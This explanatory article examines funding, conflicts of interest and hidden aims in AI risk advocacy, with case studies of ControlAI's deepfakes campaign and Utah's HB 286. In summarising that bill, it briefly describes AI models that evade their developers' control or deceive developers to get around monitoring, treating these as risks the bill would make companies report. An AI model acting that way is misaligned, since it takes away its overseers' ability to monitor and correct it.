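# Disclosure of funders, affiliations and underlying aims in AI risk advocacy

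## What could an AI risk advocate disclose, and to whom?

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade the public or officials to act on severe harms from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Charities, lobbying groups, campaign committees, bloggers, video makers and some AI companies all take part. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, its wealthy donors spent about a decade mainly funding work that urged elite institutions to take the danger seriously. More recently, some groups have tried to reach mass audiences, for instance by sponsoring YouTube videos, and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 US midterms. AI investors and executives fund rival groups that campaign against the rules these advocates want.

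Disclosure here means telling people facts about an advocate that might change how much weight they give the advocate's argument. Public disputes about disclosure tend to mix up three kinds of fact.

One is money: who pays for the organisation, the campaign or the speaker's salary. Payments leave records, so outsiders can often check them.

Advocates can also have ties and financial stakes, whether or not anyone pays them for advocacy. A volunteer may own shares in an AI company, for example. The early investors in Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety work. Family ties are also relevant. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive and the wife of Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and a prominent figure in effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses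 evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

An advocate could also disclose any underlying aim, meaning a further goal behind the policy they support. For example, someone may back a law against deepfakes because deepfakes hurt people, because the law would give a state its first power over AI models, or for both reasons. Critics have accused campaigners of hiding such aims behind bills, including one in Utah. No register lists aims, so outsiders can at best compare what advocates say to one audience with what they have written for another.

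### Findable, or told

An advocate can disclose a fact passively, by publishing it where anyone who looks will find it, on a website or in a tax filing. Active disclosure means telling the audience directly when asking for their support.

The Clear Picture Project, an invented charity, campaigns for a state law against sexual deepfakes. Its funding page shows that four-fifths of its budget comes from a foundation that works to prevent human extinction from AI. Its director's biography mentions that she owns shares in an AI developer. According to a strategy paper in the site's archive, the project values deepfake laws partly because they establish that a state may regulate AI models at all. When the director testifies to a committee, she introduces herself as the head of a child-protection charity, describes two victims and asks for a yes vote. The members have eleven bills to consider, and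 none of them has opened the website.

She has not lied, and the project's passive disclosure is better than most because it covers money, stake and aim. But the project made no active disclosure. She could have fixed that in a few sentences by saying that most of the project's money comes from a foundation concerned with catastrophic AI risk, that she owns shares in an AI company, and that the project wants this law both for its own sake and as a first step. Saying so might have lost her votes, which is why advocates are tempted to leave such facts on the website.

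Active disclosure can be brief. In the Inquirer's article, a passage about OpenAI and an attack on its chief executive's home ends with a bracketed note that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Readers learn about the partnership alongside the coverage it might influence.

### Four audiences

Legislators need to know whether a witness's funder or employer would gain or lose under a bill. It also helps them to know the witness's underlying aim, because a definition or agency they create for one purpose can later serve another.

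Coalition partners probably care more about aims than about money. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, listed Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among recent endorsers of a shared declaration on AI policy. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. The Inquirer points out that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. A union that endorses a bill has to guess which clauses its partner would give up in the final negotiations, and it will guess badly if it doesn't know what the partner wants most.

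Journalists need legal names, amounts, dates and filings that they can check. Passive disclosure reaches other people mainly through them. Some journalists have funders to declare too, since AI safety donors support a centre for AI journalism.

Members of the public have the least time and reason to look anything up. All the videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. Few viewers who came for a favourite presenter will look up ControlAI's donors, so most will learn about the sponsor only from what is in the video.

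### Three legal forms

A US group's legal form partly determines what it must publish. A 501(c)(3), such as the Future of Life Institute, is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby freely and take some part in elections, and it need not publish its donors' names. A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit on elections if it acts independently of the candidates, and it must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

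When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing names the 501(c)(4), and the public may be unable to trace the money further. Political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify is called dark money. Campaigners on both sides of the AI dispute have built networks that combine 501(c)(4)s with super PACs.

### Who pays for AI risk advocacy

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly fund. It was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the new name to its growing number of other donors, who supplied over $200 million across all its causes that year. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, on current pace,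 more than $1 billion in 2026.

Those sums are not an advocacy budget. The biggest grants named on the same page are for research: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend); more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The published figures do not show how much of the total pays for persuasion.

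The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Tallinn, who helped to build Skype. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, nearly all with the recipient's name, amount and purpose, and gives Tallinn as the source of each. Part of the total depends on recipients raising matching donations. The recommendations include $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for the campaign group Encode. These four work closest to politics and the press and account for about 11% of the total, though one could count more recipients in that category. Three of the twelve people who evaluated applications chose to stay anonymous. The fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

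The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. Its *Finances* page reports spending $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charities and $5.8 million to media and outreach. The institute takes no money from AI companies. The page names Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as by far its largest donor and adds that he has no role in its decisions. It also states that Tallinn sits on the board and has donated in the past, but it does not mention his investment in Anthropic.

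The Future of Life Institute's funding information is public, but it shows how much work passive disclosure can leave to the reader. On its finances page, the institute says that it did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the shortfall from funds that work as an endowment. Its *Financial Statements*, available in the German parliament's lobby register, show that one donor supplied 99% of the year's revenue, and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's own executive director. Lightcone may well hold money that began as Buterin's 2021 gift, since the institute's 2022 accounts record $372.7 million in grants to other charities. The institute does not explain that connection in its 2025 accounts or on the finances page.

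AI companies and their staff now pay for advocacy as well. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given a second $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, on the condition that the group not use either gift to influence elections. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. The bipartisan one raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the network (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

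Anthropic's condition keeps its own gifts out of campaigns, but once those gifts cover a group's educational work, the group can still spend other donors' money on elections. A voter who hears about the condition has therefore learned less than it seems. The public mostly cannot see who those other donors are. When Axios published *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* in June 2026, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, which leaves about $60 million from donors whom the law does not require the group to name.

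More such money may be coming. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) expects staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to have large sums to give away as they become able to sell their shares. Mowshowitz has evaluated grants for Tallinn's fund three times. He tells his readers that anonymous benefactors pay for his writing and do not try to influence it, but readers cannot check this without knowing who the benefactors are.

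### Who pays for the other side

The main industry network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians from both parties (Fortune, 2025). Its filings name the large donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker openly critical of the network, counts $80.8 million in reported receipts. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* links most of these gifts to the original FEC records.

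Leading the Future is structured like its rival. It passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Its 501(c)(4) affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $59 million more than the receipts in the tracker. The difference could be unpaid pledges or money inside Build American AI, but outsiders cannot tell which.

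Meta also backs super PACs, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, has launched one of his own. The Inquirer gives no amounts for either.

The two camps' election spending is closer than their fundraising claims suggest. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reproduces a CNBC tally of FEC filings to 20 October 2026, which puts Leading the Future at about $34 million and the groups that favour stronger safeguards at about $39 million. Sledge puts the two networks' spending in the primaries at $50.7 million, while CNBC's figures add up to about $58 million. The largest single fight was a Democratic primary in New York, which Alex Bores, the author of a state AI safety law, lost. Think Big spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee in the Public First network spent about $15 million for him.

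### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, argued in a post on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had used $1 billion to manufacture Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI catastrophe and calls them a top-down movement.

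The charge that funding is concentrated holds up well. One man supplies the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, one donor supplied 99% of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025, and one couple provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. The billion-dollar figure is weaker evidence, because Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, including laboratory research as well as campaigning. Coefficient Giving alone may spend more than that in 2026, mostly on work other than persuasion. Sacks offered no evidence connecting the grants to the polling gap between China and the United States, which has many possible causes.

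The donors and the public also fear different things. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and job losses. The Seismic Foundation, itself an AI safety group, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If the donors' money had created the public's distrust, that distrust would probably look more like the donors' own. But Seismic's finding also gives advocates a motive to campaign on something other than extinction, so it does not rule out unstated aims.

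The attacks grew sharper in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior administration figures had turned on EA, and *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to target Amodei himself. A White House memo called EA catastrophist, globalist and sectarian, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

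EA's leaders answered in November in interviews for AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that people sometimes misread the movement because its ideas are strange, and that EA could explain itself better. He denied that EA is the same as AI safety, and said that global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of the charity platform Giving What We Can, defended EA's lack of a leader or spokesperson but conceded that its story sometimes goes untold as a result. The philosopher Peter Singer had made a similar case in October in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, citing the charity evaluator GiveWell, which says that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the organisations it recommends and estimates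 that this will save over 340,000 lives.

Robinson's claim about money is plausible for the past, though Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 could narrow the gap. His own centre is listed as a 2025 recipient of $117,000 from Tallinn. His reply is a fairly good answer to the accusation that EA is a doomsday cult. It leaves Sacks's complaint about influence mostly unanswered, because a movement can spend most of its money on malaria nets and still fund an AI campaign whose audience has never heard of the funder.

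## Were campaigns on deepfakes, child safety and bias a cover for concern about extinction?

Sacks accused EA's donors of buying public opinion. Other critics accuse campaigners of misleading lawmakers about what they want. According to this "Trojan horse" charge, campaigners propose narrow rules against present harms, such as deepfakes or biased decisions, as a cover for an aim they do not state. Critics usually take that aim to be control over the most advanced AI models, which campaigners supposedly want because they think such models could wipe out humanity.

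The charge is that the backers had a further aim and hid it from the people whose support they wanted. The harshest versions add that they cared little about the deepfakes or the children. One of these claims can be true without the others, because someone may sincerely hold several aims and disclose them all. A campaign's slogans are therefore not enough to judge the charge. It also depends on what the backers believed, what their proposal would have done as law, and how much a legislator could have found out before voting.

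### Deepfakes

ControlAI, the British non-profit that now pays for YouTube videos about AI risk, campaigned for a ban on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. It defined them as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would take for real. *Campaign against Deepfakes*, a summary ControlAI published later, argues that no law effectively stops people from making and spreading them. The group wrote a policy report and draft bills for the UK and the US. By its own count, 64 UK legislators publicly endorsed its policy, including MPs and members of the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament. It also led an international coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, whose members came mostly from outside AI risk work.

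ControlAI proposed banning deepfakes "across the supply chain", which would cover the companies whose models and services make deepfakes possible as well as the people who make them. This is a sensible way to go after deepfakes, because the companies are fewer and easier to find than the people. The ban could also appeal to someone worried about extinction, as a precedent for regulating AI developers. It serves both purposes, so the proposal is not evidence of which mattered more to ControlAI. By itself, the ban would have done little about extinction, because requiring companies to stop a model from producing fake videos does not limit how powerful the next model may be.

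There is little doubt that ControlAI was concerned about extinction when it campaigned on deepfakes. In November and December 2023, just before the deepfakes campaign, it campaigned against exempting foundation models (large general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots) from the EU's AI Act. Since March 2025 it has campaigned against the development of superintelligence, which it warns could lead to human extinction. It also lists as an achievement that its deepfakes partners came "chiefly" from outside "the AI risk sphere", which suggests that it saw itself as part of that sphere.

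In February 2026, people argued about ControlAI's deepfakes campaign on an online forum where many people in AI safety write. They were commenting on an essay in which the designer of ControlAI's superintelligence campaign accused AI policy organisations of avoiding the subject of extinction. One critic called the deepfakes campaign misleading, saying it greatly exaggerated the problem, used cherry-picked statistics and appealed to mood instead of making an argument. The critic also guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, reasoning that nobody who thought carefully about costs and benefits would regulate AI heavily because of deepfakes alone, so the real motive was probably to slow AI down.

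The campaigner denied that any ControlAI campaign had misled people about deepfakes, and said that the web page was for the general public and the full arguments were in the policy report. Most people find non-consensual sexual images deeply immoral whether or not they have heard of extinction risk. The campaigner asked the critic to point to any exaggerated passages and to say how serious ControlAI was supposed to think deepfakes were.

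The critic's guess rests on a cost-benefit judgment that many people don't share. Dozens of legislators and a coalition of groups with no stake in AI risk thought deepfakes were bad enough to justify a ban, so ControlAI's staff could plausibly have thought so too. The critic also gave no example of a cherry-picked statistic. But the campaigner never said whether slowing AI had been one of ControlAI's reasons, which was the more interesting half of the accusation. ControlAI dropped the subject after about half a year, and the essay describes its early campaigns as short-lived efforts to get funding going. That makes the choice of deepfakes look at least partly tactical, though it doesn't show that the concern was insincere.

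It is harder to tell whether ControlAI concealed its larger worry. The campaigner wrote that in this early period the group "talked about extinction risks, but also many other things", and listed campaigns around the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the EU AI Act and deepfakes. ControlAI's summary of the deepfakes campaign doesn't mention extinction. Neither statement shows what the 64 legislators heard when ControlAI asked for their support. A legislator who checked the group's previous work would have learned that it cared about the most powerful models, but legislators and coalition partners approached about sexual images and fraud had no particular reason to check.

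The campaigner has since adopted a strict standard. According to the February comments, many people would think it dishonest for someone who works in AI policy and believes in extinction risk not to make that belief abundantly clear, and the campaigner agreed. A deepfakes campaign that mentioned extinction only elsewhere would fail that standard.

ControlAI's later record also weakens the practical case for keeping quiet about extinction. The campaigner claims that 112 UK lawmakers have backed the openly extinction-focused campaign in a little over a year, roughly the pace at which legislators signed up against deepfakes. One commenter counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 and doubted that signing had demanded much of them, but the same doubt applies to the 64 who backed the deepfakes campaign.

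### What Utah's HB 286 would have done

Critics have made the charge in most detail about a Utah bill. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, an openly partisan attack from the right, calls the bill's child-safety framing "mere window dressing" for rules aimed at a few large AI companies.

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican state representative in Utah who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, on 19 January 2026. A House committee endorsed an amended version eight days later. The amended text, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), sets out two sets of duties, one for catastrophes and one for children. Both apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach, and that had revenue of at least $500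 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

| | Catastrophic risk | Risk to children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers that run a chatbot which minors are likely to use and which has at least 1 million monthly users |
| Harm in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Death, injury, self-harm or severe emotional distress of a minor who talks to the chatbot |
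| Published plan | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
| Published before release | Summary of risk assessments for a new frontier model | Summary of risk assessments for a new model used in the chatbot |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days; within 24 hours to police or a safety agency if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 15 days |
| Regular reports to the state | Every three months, on risks from the company's internal use of its models | None |
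| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |

The bill's provisions on catastrophic risk almost certainly reflect the worries of people who fear losing control of AI, and they take up more of the bill than those addressing parents' worries. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could cause mass harm by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by "evading control" of its developer or user. Companies would have to report any model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke it. They would also have to explain how they protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, from theft. The bill never uses the word extinction, and its threshold of 50 casualties is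 far below that.

The child-protection half of the Utah bill is more than "window dressing" because a company that ignored it would face the same fines as one that ignored the other half. Fiefia told the committee that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part and that other states didn't require one, according to Route Fifty's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026). He had already dropped a mandatory outside audit and the creation of safety standards.

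But the way the two halves fit together gives the critics some support. If a bill's main purpose were to protect children from chatbots, it would be odd to exempt every company that hasn't trained an enormous model. HB 286 would place no duties on a smaller firm running a companion app popular with teenagers, or on a firm that built such an app on a model licensed from a larger company. The bill seems to have started as one about frontier models, with children added later. Fiefia himself put chatbots in a separate bill, HB 438, which according to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 438* passed the House by 68 votes to 1 and failed in the Senate on 5 March.

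That second bill counts against the idea that children were a pretext, because a sponsor who only wanted control over frontier models would have had little reason to put political effort into a chatbot bill. Fiefia also told Deseret News (2026) before the hearing that he had met several parents whose children had formed deep attachments to chatbots.

There was also a tactical reason to include child protection. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but his order exempted child safety, as KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) explained. Adding a child protection plan to a frontier bill gave it a better claim to that exemption. No published statement by Fiefia or his allies shows that they reasoned this way, but they could hardly have missed the advantage. An opinion article in Deseret News later accused the White House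 of breaking its promise on child safety by opposing the bill.

### What the bill's backers told people

The two national groups behind HB 286 were Encode, a youth-led campaign group, and the Secure AI Project, which lobbies for state and federal laws on severe AI risks. The press release launching the bill, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, says in its first sentence that the bill would help guard against "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It then mentions children and public safety together several times. In it, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project talks about major risks from AI, while Adam Billen of Encode talks about families, social media and protecting children. The release also describes the Secure AI Project as working to reduce "risks of severe harm from advanced AI".

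When Fiefia spoke to the committee on 27 January, the emphasis shifted to the death of a teenager. He began with Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose family is suing OpenAI. Fiefia argued that the company had rushed out the model Raine was using because it wanted to keep up with a competitor. He also mentioned the wider danger, telling members that when very powerful systems fail or people misuse them, the damage can spread fast and affect many people at once, according to Deseret News (2026).

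The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt testified too. He said he worked in film and television, had founded a technology start-up and was directing a film about AI, and he talked about his fears for his three children. Deseret News reported that the national groups working with Fiefia had put the two men in touch. The Dossier adds that Gordon-Levitt spoke at an EA conference in 2017 and that his wife has sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an organisation closely tied to the EA movement. If so, the committee might have wanted to know about those ties, but they are not evidence that anyone paid him or that he was insincere about his children.

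Some supporters presented the bill almost entirely as a child-safety measure. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, written for parents and teachers, says the bill aims to make companies think carefully about how their products affect kids. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy in general, titled its piece *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* and summarised the public-safety half as a duty to outline how companies mitigate "cyber security threats". A reader would not guess from this that the bill also covered nuclear weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

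Other supporters were more direct. The article in Deseret News defended HB 286 on conservative grounds and argued that autonomous superintelligence could harm people, quoting Sacks's own remark that there is a "nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control. According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump defending state bills that would reduce "risks at leading AI labs" as well as protect young people, so they knew the bills were not only about chatbots.

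### Could a Utah legislator have noticed?

Before the committee met, Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader in the state Senate, told Deseret News that the Senate would probably support Fiefia's chatbot bill because it dealt with consumer protection. He worried, however, that HB 286 might influence how companies build future models. At the hearing, Andrew Wood of TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models. This was the main point of the Trojan horse charge, stated as a complaint about drafting. The committee still endorsed the bill by eight votes to none, with two members not voting.

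The aim of addressing catastrophic risks was also visible in the bill's text. Its opening description refers to "frontier artificial intelligence models", and the first set of duties has the heading "Public safety plan for catastrophic risks". KUER reported in February that companies would have to review catastrophic risks.

The bill's backers were less forthcoming about money and organisation. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign on 14 January, five days before he introduced the bill. He was running for the state Senate and did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. The donation is unlikely to have bought the bill, though the timing looks bad. Doris had registered as a lobbyist in Utah the previous October, so work on the issue had begun months before the donation, and Fiefia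 had already passed a law on online privacy. Encode was more likely supporting an ally. His colleagues still had good reason to want to know about the donation when he asked for their votes.

The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist, and its co-founder also registered to lobby. The launch release had quoted both groups by name in January, and Deseret News had named both as sponsors of a poll, so the Washington Examiner overstates its case when it presents their role in the dispute as previously unreported. The earlier coverage did not say who funded them.

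Sources differ on who sponsored that poll. Deseret News reported that the polling firm Public Opinion Strategies conducted it in January for the Secure AI Project and Encode together. The Dossier claims that the Secure AI Project commissioned it and passed the data to Encode. The Examiner first says that Encode paid for it and later that the Secure AI Project helped to commission it. Joint sponsorship is most likely, since it fits most of what all three published. The launch release cited the results as "a recent statewide survey" without disclosing that the two groups quoted beside them had paid for the poll. That omission is small and easy to fix, but it matters more than how the groups divided the cost.

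The release reports that 90% of Utah voters supported requiring developers to adopt protocols that "manage critical risks and protect children", but someone who cared only about protecting children could have said yes to both. Deseret News reported that more than 90% supported every component of the bill, which is better evidence if the pollsters asked about each component separately. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that supported HB 286, ran a separate survey of 6,200 voters nationally, including more than 500 in Utah. More than 70% of the Utah voters wanted companies held seriously liable if AI damages public infrastructure or is used to seriously harm people. That question was not about children, so the public-safety half of the bill probably had solid support of its own, though somewhat less than the combined question suggests.

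Encode used the poll in a mass text-message campaign. The messages told voters that "an unelected White House bureaucrat" was trying to override them and urged them to press their representatives to support the bill.

### The White House letter and the bill's failure

The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence letter dated 12 February, does not accuse the bill's backers of using children as cover. It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and gives no further reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them.

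Supporters blamed the letter for the bill's defeat. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group, told Axios that it had created enough confusion to doom the bill. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House "circled" HB 286, or put it on hold, on 5 February, a week before the letter. White House officials were already talking to Fiefia by then, so their private pressure may have caused the delay, though Cullimore's doubts may have been enough without it. HB 286 never got a floor vote, and on 6 March the House filed it among the bills that had not passed.

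If lawmakers had turned against HB 286 only because they saw through its child-safety framing, HB 438, which dealt directly with children and chatbots, should have done better. It did much better in the House, but both bills failed in the same week.

### Nebraska and Tennessee

The two groups ran similar campaigns in other Republican states. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found from public records that they hired Nebraska lobbyists from the same law firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January. It also found that they had spent nearly $50,000 between them on lobbying there by mid-March. A Republican introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act on 15 January. The bill would require companies that run AI chatbots to submit and publish safety plans and to set up a formal system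 for reducing risks. The Dossier calls it nearly identical to HB 286.

In Tennessee, the groups again registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a bill requiring published safety plans. Although based in Washington and San Francisco, the groups also run an organization called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promotes a poll they commissioned.

The Examiner treats the shared law firms as a sign of coordination between the two groups. They did coordinate, but that was already public, since they had issued a joint press release in Utah. The pattern does show that HB 286 was part of a national programme to pass frontier transparency laws in state legislatures, and not only a response to Utah's chatbot tragedies. A Utah legislator might have judged the bill differently on learning that Nebraska had a very similar one. In Nebraska, the backers put the general aim in the bill's title,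 which refers to risk management and doesn't mention children.

The groups' replies are consistent with this. Billen told the Examiner that Encode is non-partisan and works with anyone who shares its goals, and that it had supported Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said his group was proud to support legislators of both parties "in protecting children and the public from risks of severe harm from advanced AI". The phrase names children first but also covers catastrophe. The spokesman who answered questions about Nebraska and Tennessee used almost the same words. In April another *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported that White House officials had pushed lawmakers in other Republican states to change their bills.

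### Following the money

The accusers disagree about what the hidden aim is, and each got part of the funding wrong.

The Examiner argues that Encode and the Secure AI Project are fronts for the left. It cites 2024 tax documents showing $125,000 to Encode from Hopelab, which belongs to the network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, whose founders are major Democratic donors. If the newspaper reports the documents accurately, these gifts are evidence of left-leaning support. But they are smaller than the gifts Encode received from AI risk donors soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records $250,000 in general support, and Tallinn's fund recommended the $516,000 mentioned in the previous section.

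The Dossier blames Moskovitz. It correctly says that Encode gets money from the Future of Life Institute, but its claim that the institute draws its money from a donor network "anchored by" Moskovitz is badly misleading. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's past grants to the institute at about $1.9 million. In 2021 Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by a right-of-centre watchdog. Open Philanthropy's grants equal about 0.3% of that gift. It would be more accurate to say that a cryptocurrency billionaire indirectly supported the Utah campaign.

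Moskovitz's connection with the Secure AI Project is through Nick Beckstead, its chief executive and co-founder, who spent seven years at Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. Neither The Dossier nor the Examiner cites a grant from Moskovitz to the group, and the group doesn't publish a list of its donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the Secure AI Project among its 2025 recipients. The fund recommended $383,000 but had already advanced the group $520,000 before the round ended, so the group appears to have received the larger amount. Tallinn therefore supported each of the two groups behind HB 286 with about half a million dollars in a single round. The Dossier argues that the bill served Anthropic's interests because it resembled a California law that Anthropic had supported. The article does not mention Tallinn's early investment in Anthropic, which would have been the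 most relevant fact for that argument. The investment does not show that he supported the groups to help the company, and HB 286 would have put new duties on Anthropic as well as its rivals, assuming Anthropic met the bill's thresholds.

A legislator could have found some information about who was funding the campaign in an evening by reading Encode's donations page and then the published grant lists, which is a form of passive disclosure. None of the groups' public statements about HB 286 at its launch included this information.

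### Encode and algorithmic bias

Sneha Revanur founded Encode as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was in high school in California, and it took up frontier models later. According to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, the group focused at first on AI in criminal justice and surveillance, got most of its money from the Omidyar Network and described algorithms as tools of oppression. By October 2023 it had more than 600 student members in over 30 countries. *Tech and Society General*, a page by Susan Crown Exchange, which has funded Encode, describes it as a coalition of young activists "fighting for human rights, accountability, and justice in artificial intelligence".

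By 2026 Encode had dropped "Justice" from its name and was lobbying Republican legislatures for rules on weapons and loss of control. In the Utah press release it described itself as America's leading youth voice on AI policy, working for "American dominance" in the technology, national security and child safety.

Encode's early funding came from donors interested in technology and social justice, and gifts from AI risk donors came years later. If its early work on bias had been a cover for concern about extinction, one would expect signs of that concern, or money from people who share it, from the start. The sequence fits a group that changed its priorities much better than one that hid them. The new donors may have contributed to the change. So may the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, which changed the priorities of many people who worked on AI policy, or the fact that Encode's members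 were growing up. The public record doesn't establish which of these influenced the change.

Encode seems to have played down its past on the left. The Examiner, relying partly on InfluenceWatch, reports that blog posts from before October 2023 about racism in algorithms and about the US immigration enforcement agency have disappeared from its site. Revanur's LinkedIn page no longer mentions an internship with a left-wing Democratic congresswoman. Organisations often rewrite their websites, and a group that lobbies Republicans has an obvious reason to do so. But a Republican legislator who looked up Encode in 2026 would have found less about its origins than three years earlier.

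Encode's newer donors seem to have valued something other than its work on bias. The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund had separate panels of evaluators for general applications, "freedom" and "fairness". Of the $516,000 recommended for Encode, $504,000 came from the freedom panel and $12,000 from the general panel. The fairness panel recommended nothing. All three panels could consider any eligible application, so Encode's history on algorithmic fairness evidently did not persuade the fairness panel to support it. The published figures don't show whether those evaluators objected to Encode's change of direction or preferred other groups.

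Encode says on its *Donate* page that it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, but has accepted donations from ordinary employees of all those companies. It lists the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, along with the Heising-Simons Foundation and several youth and family foundations. The page doesn't give amounts or mention Tallinn, who invested in a frontier company but isn't covered by the ban on executives. A student who joined in 2021 to fight biased policing software could learn from the page that AI risk donors now support the group, but only if they already knew what the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were for.

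## When is a coalition or grassroots group a front for its funder?

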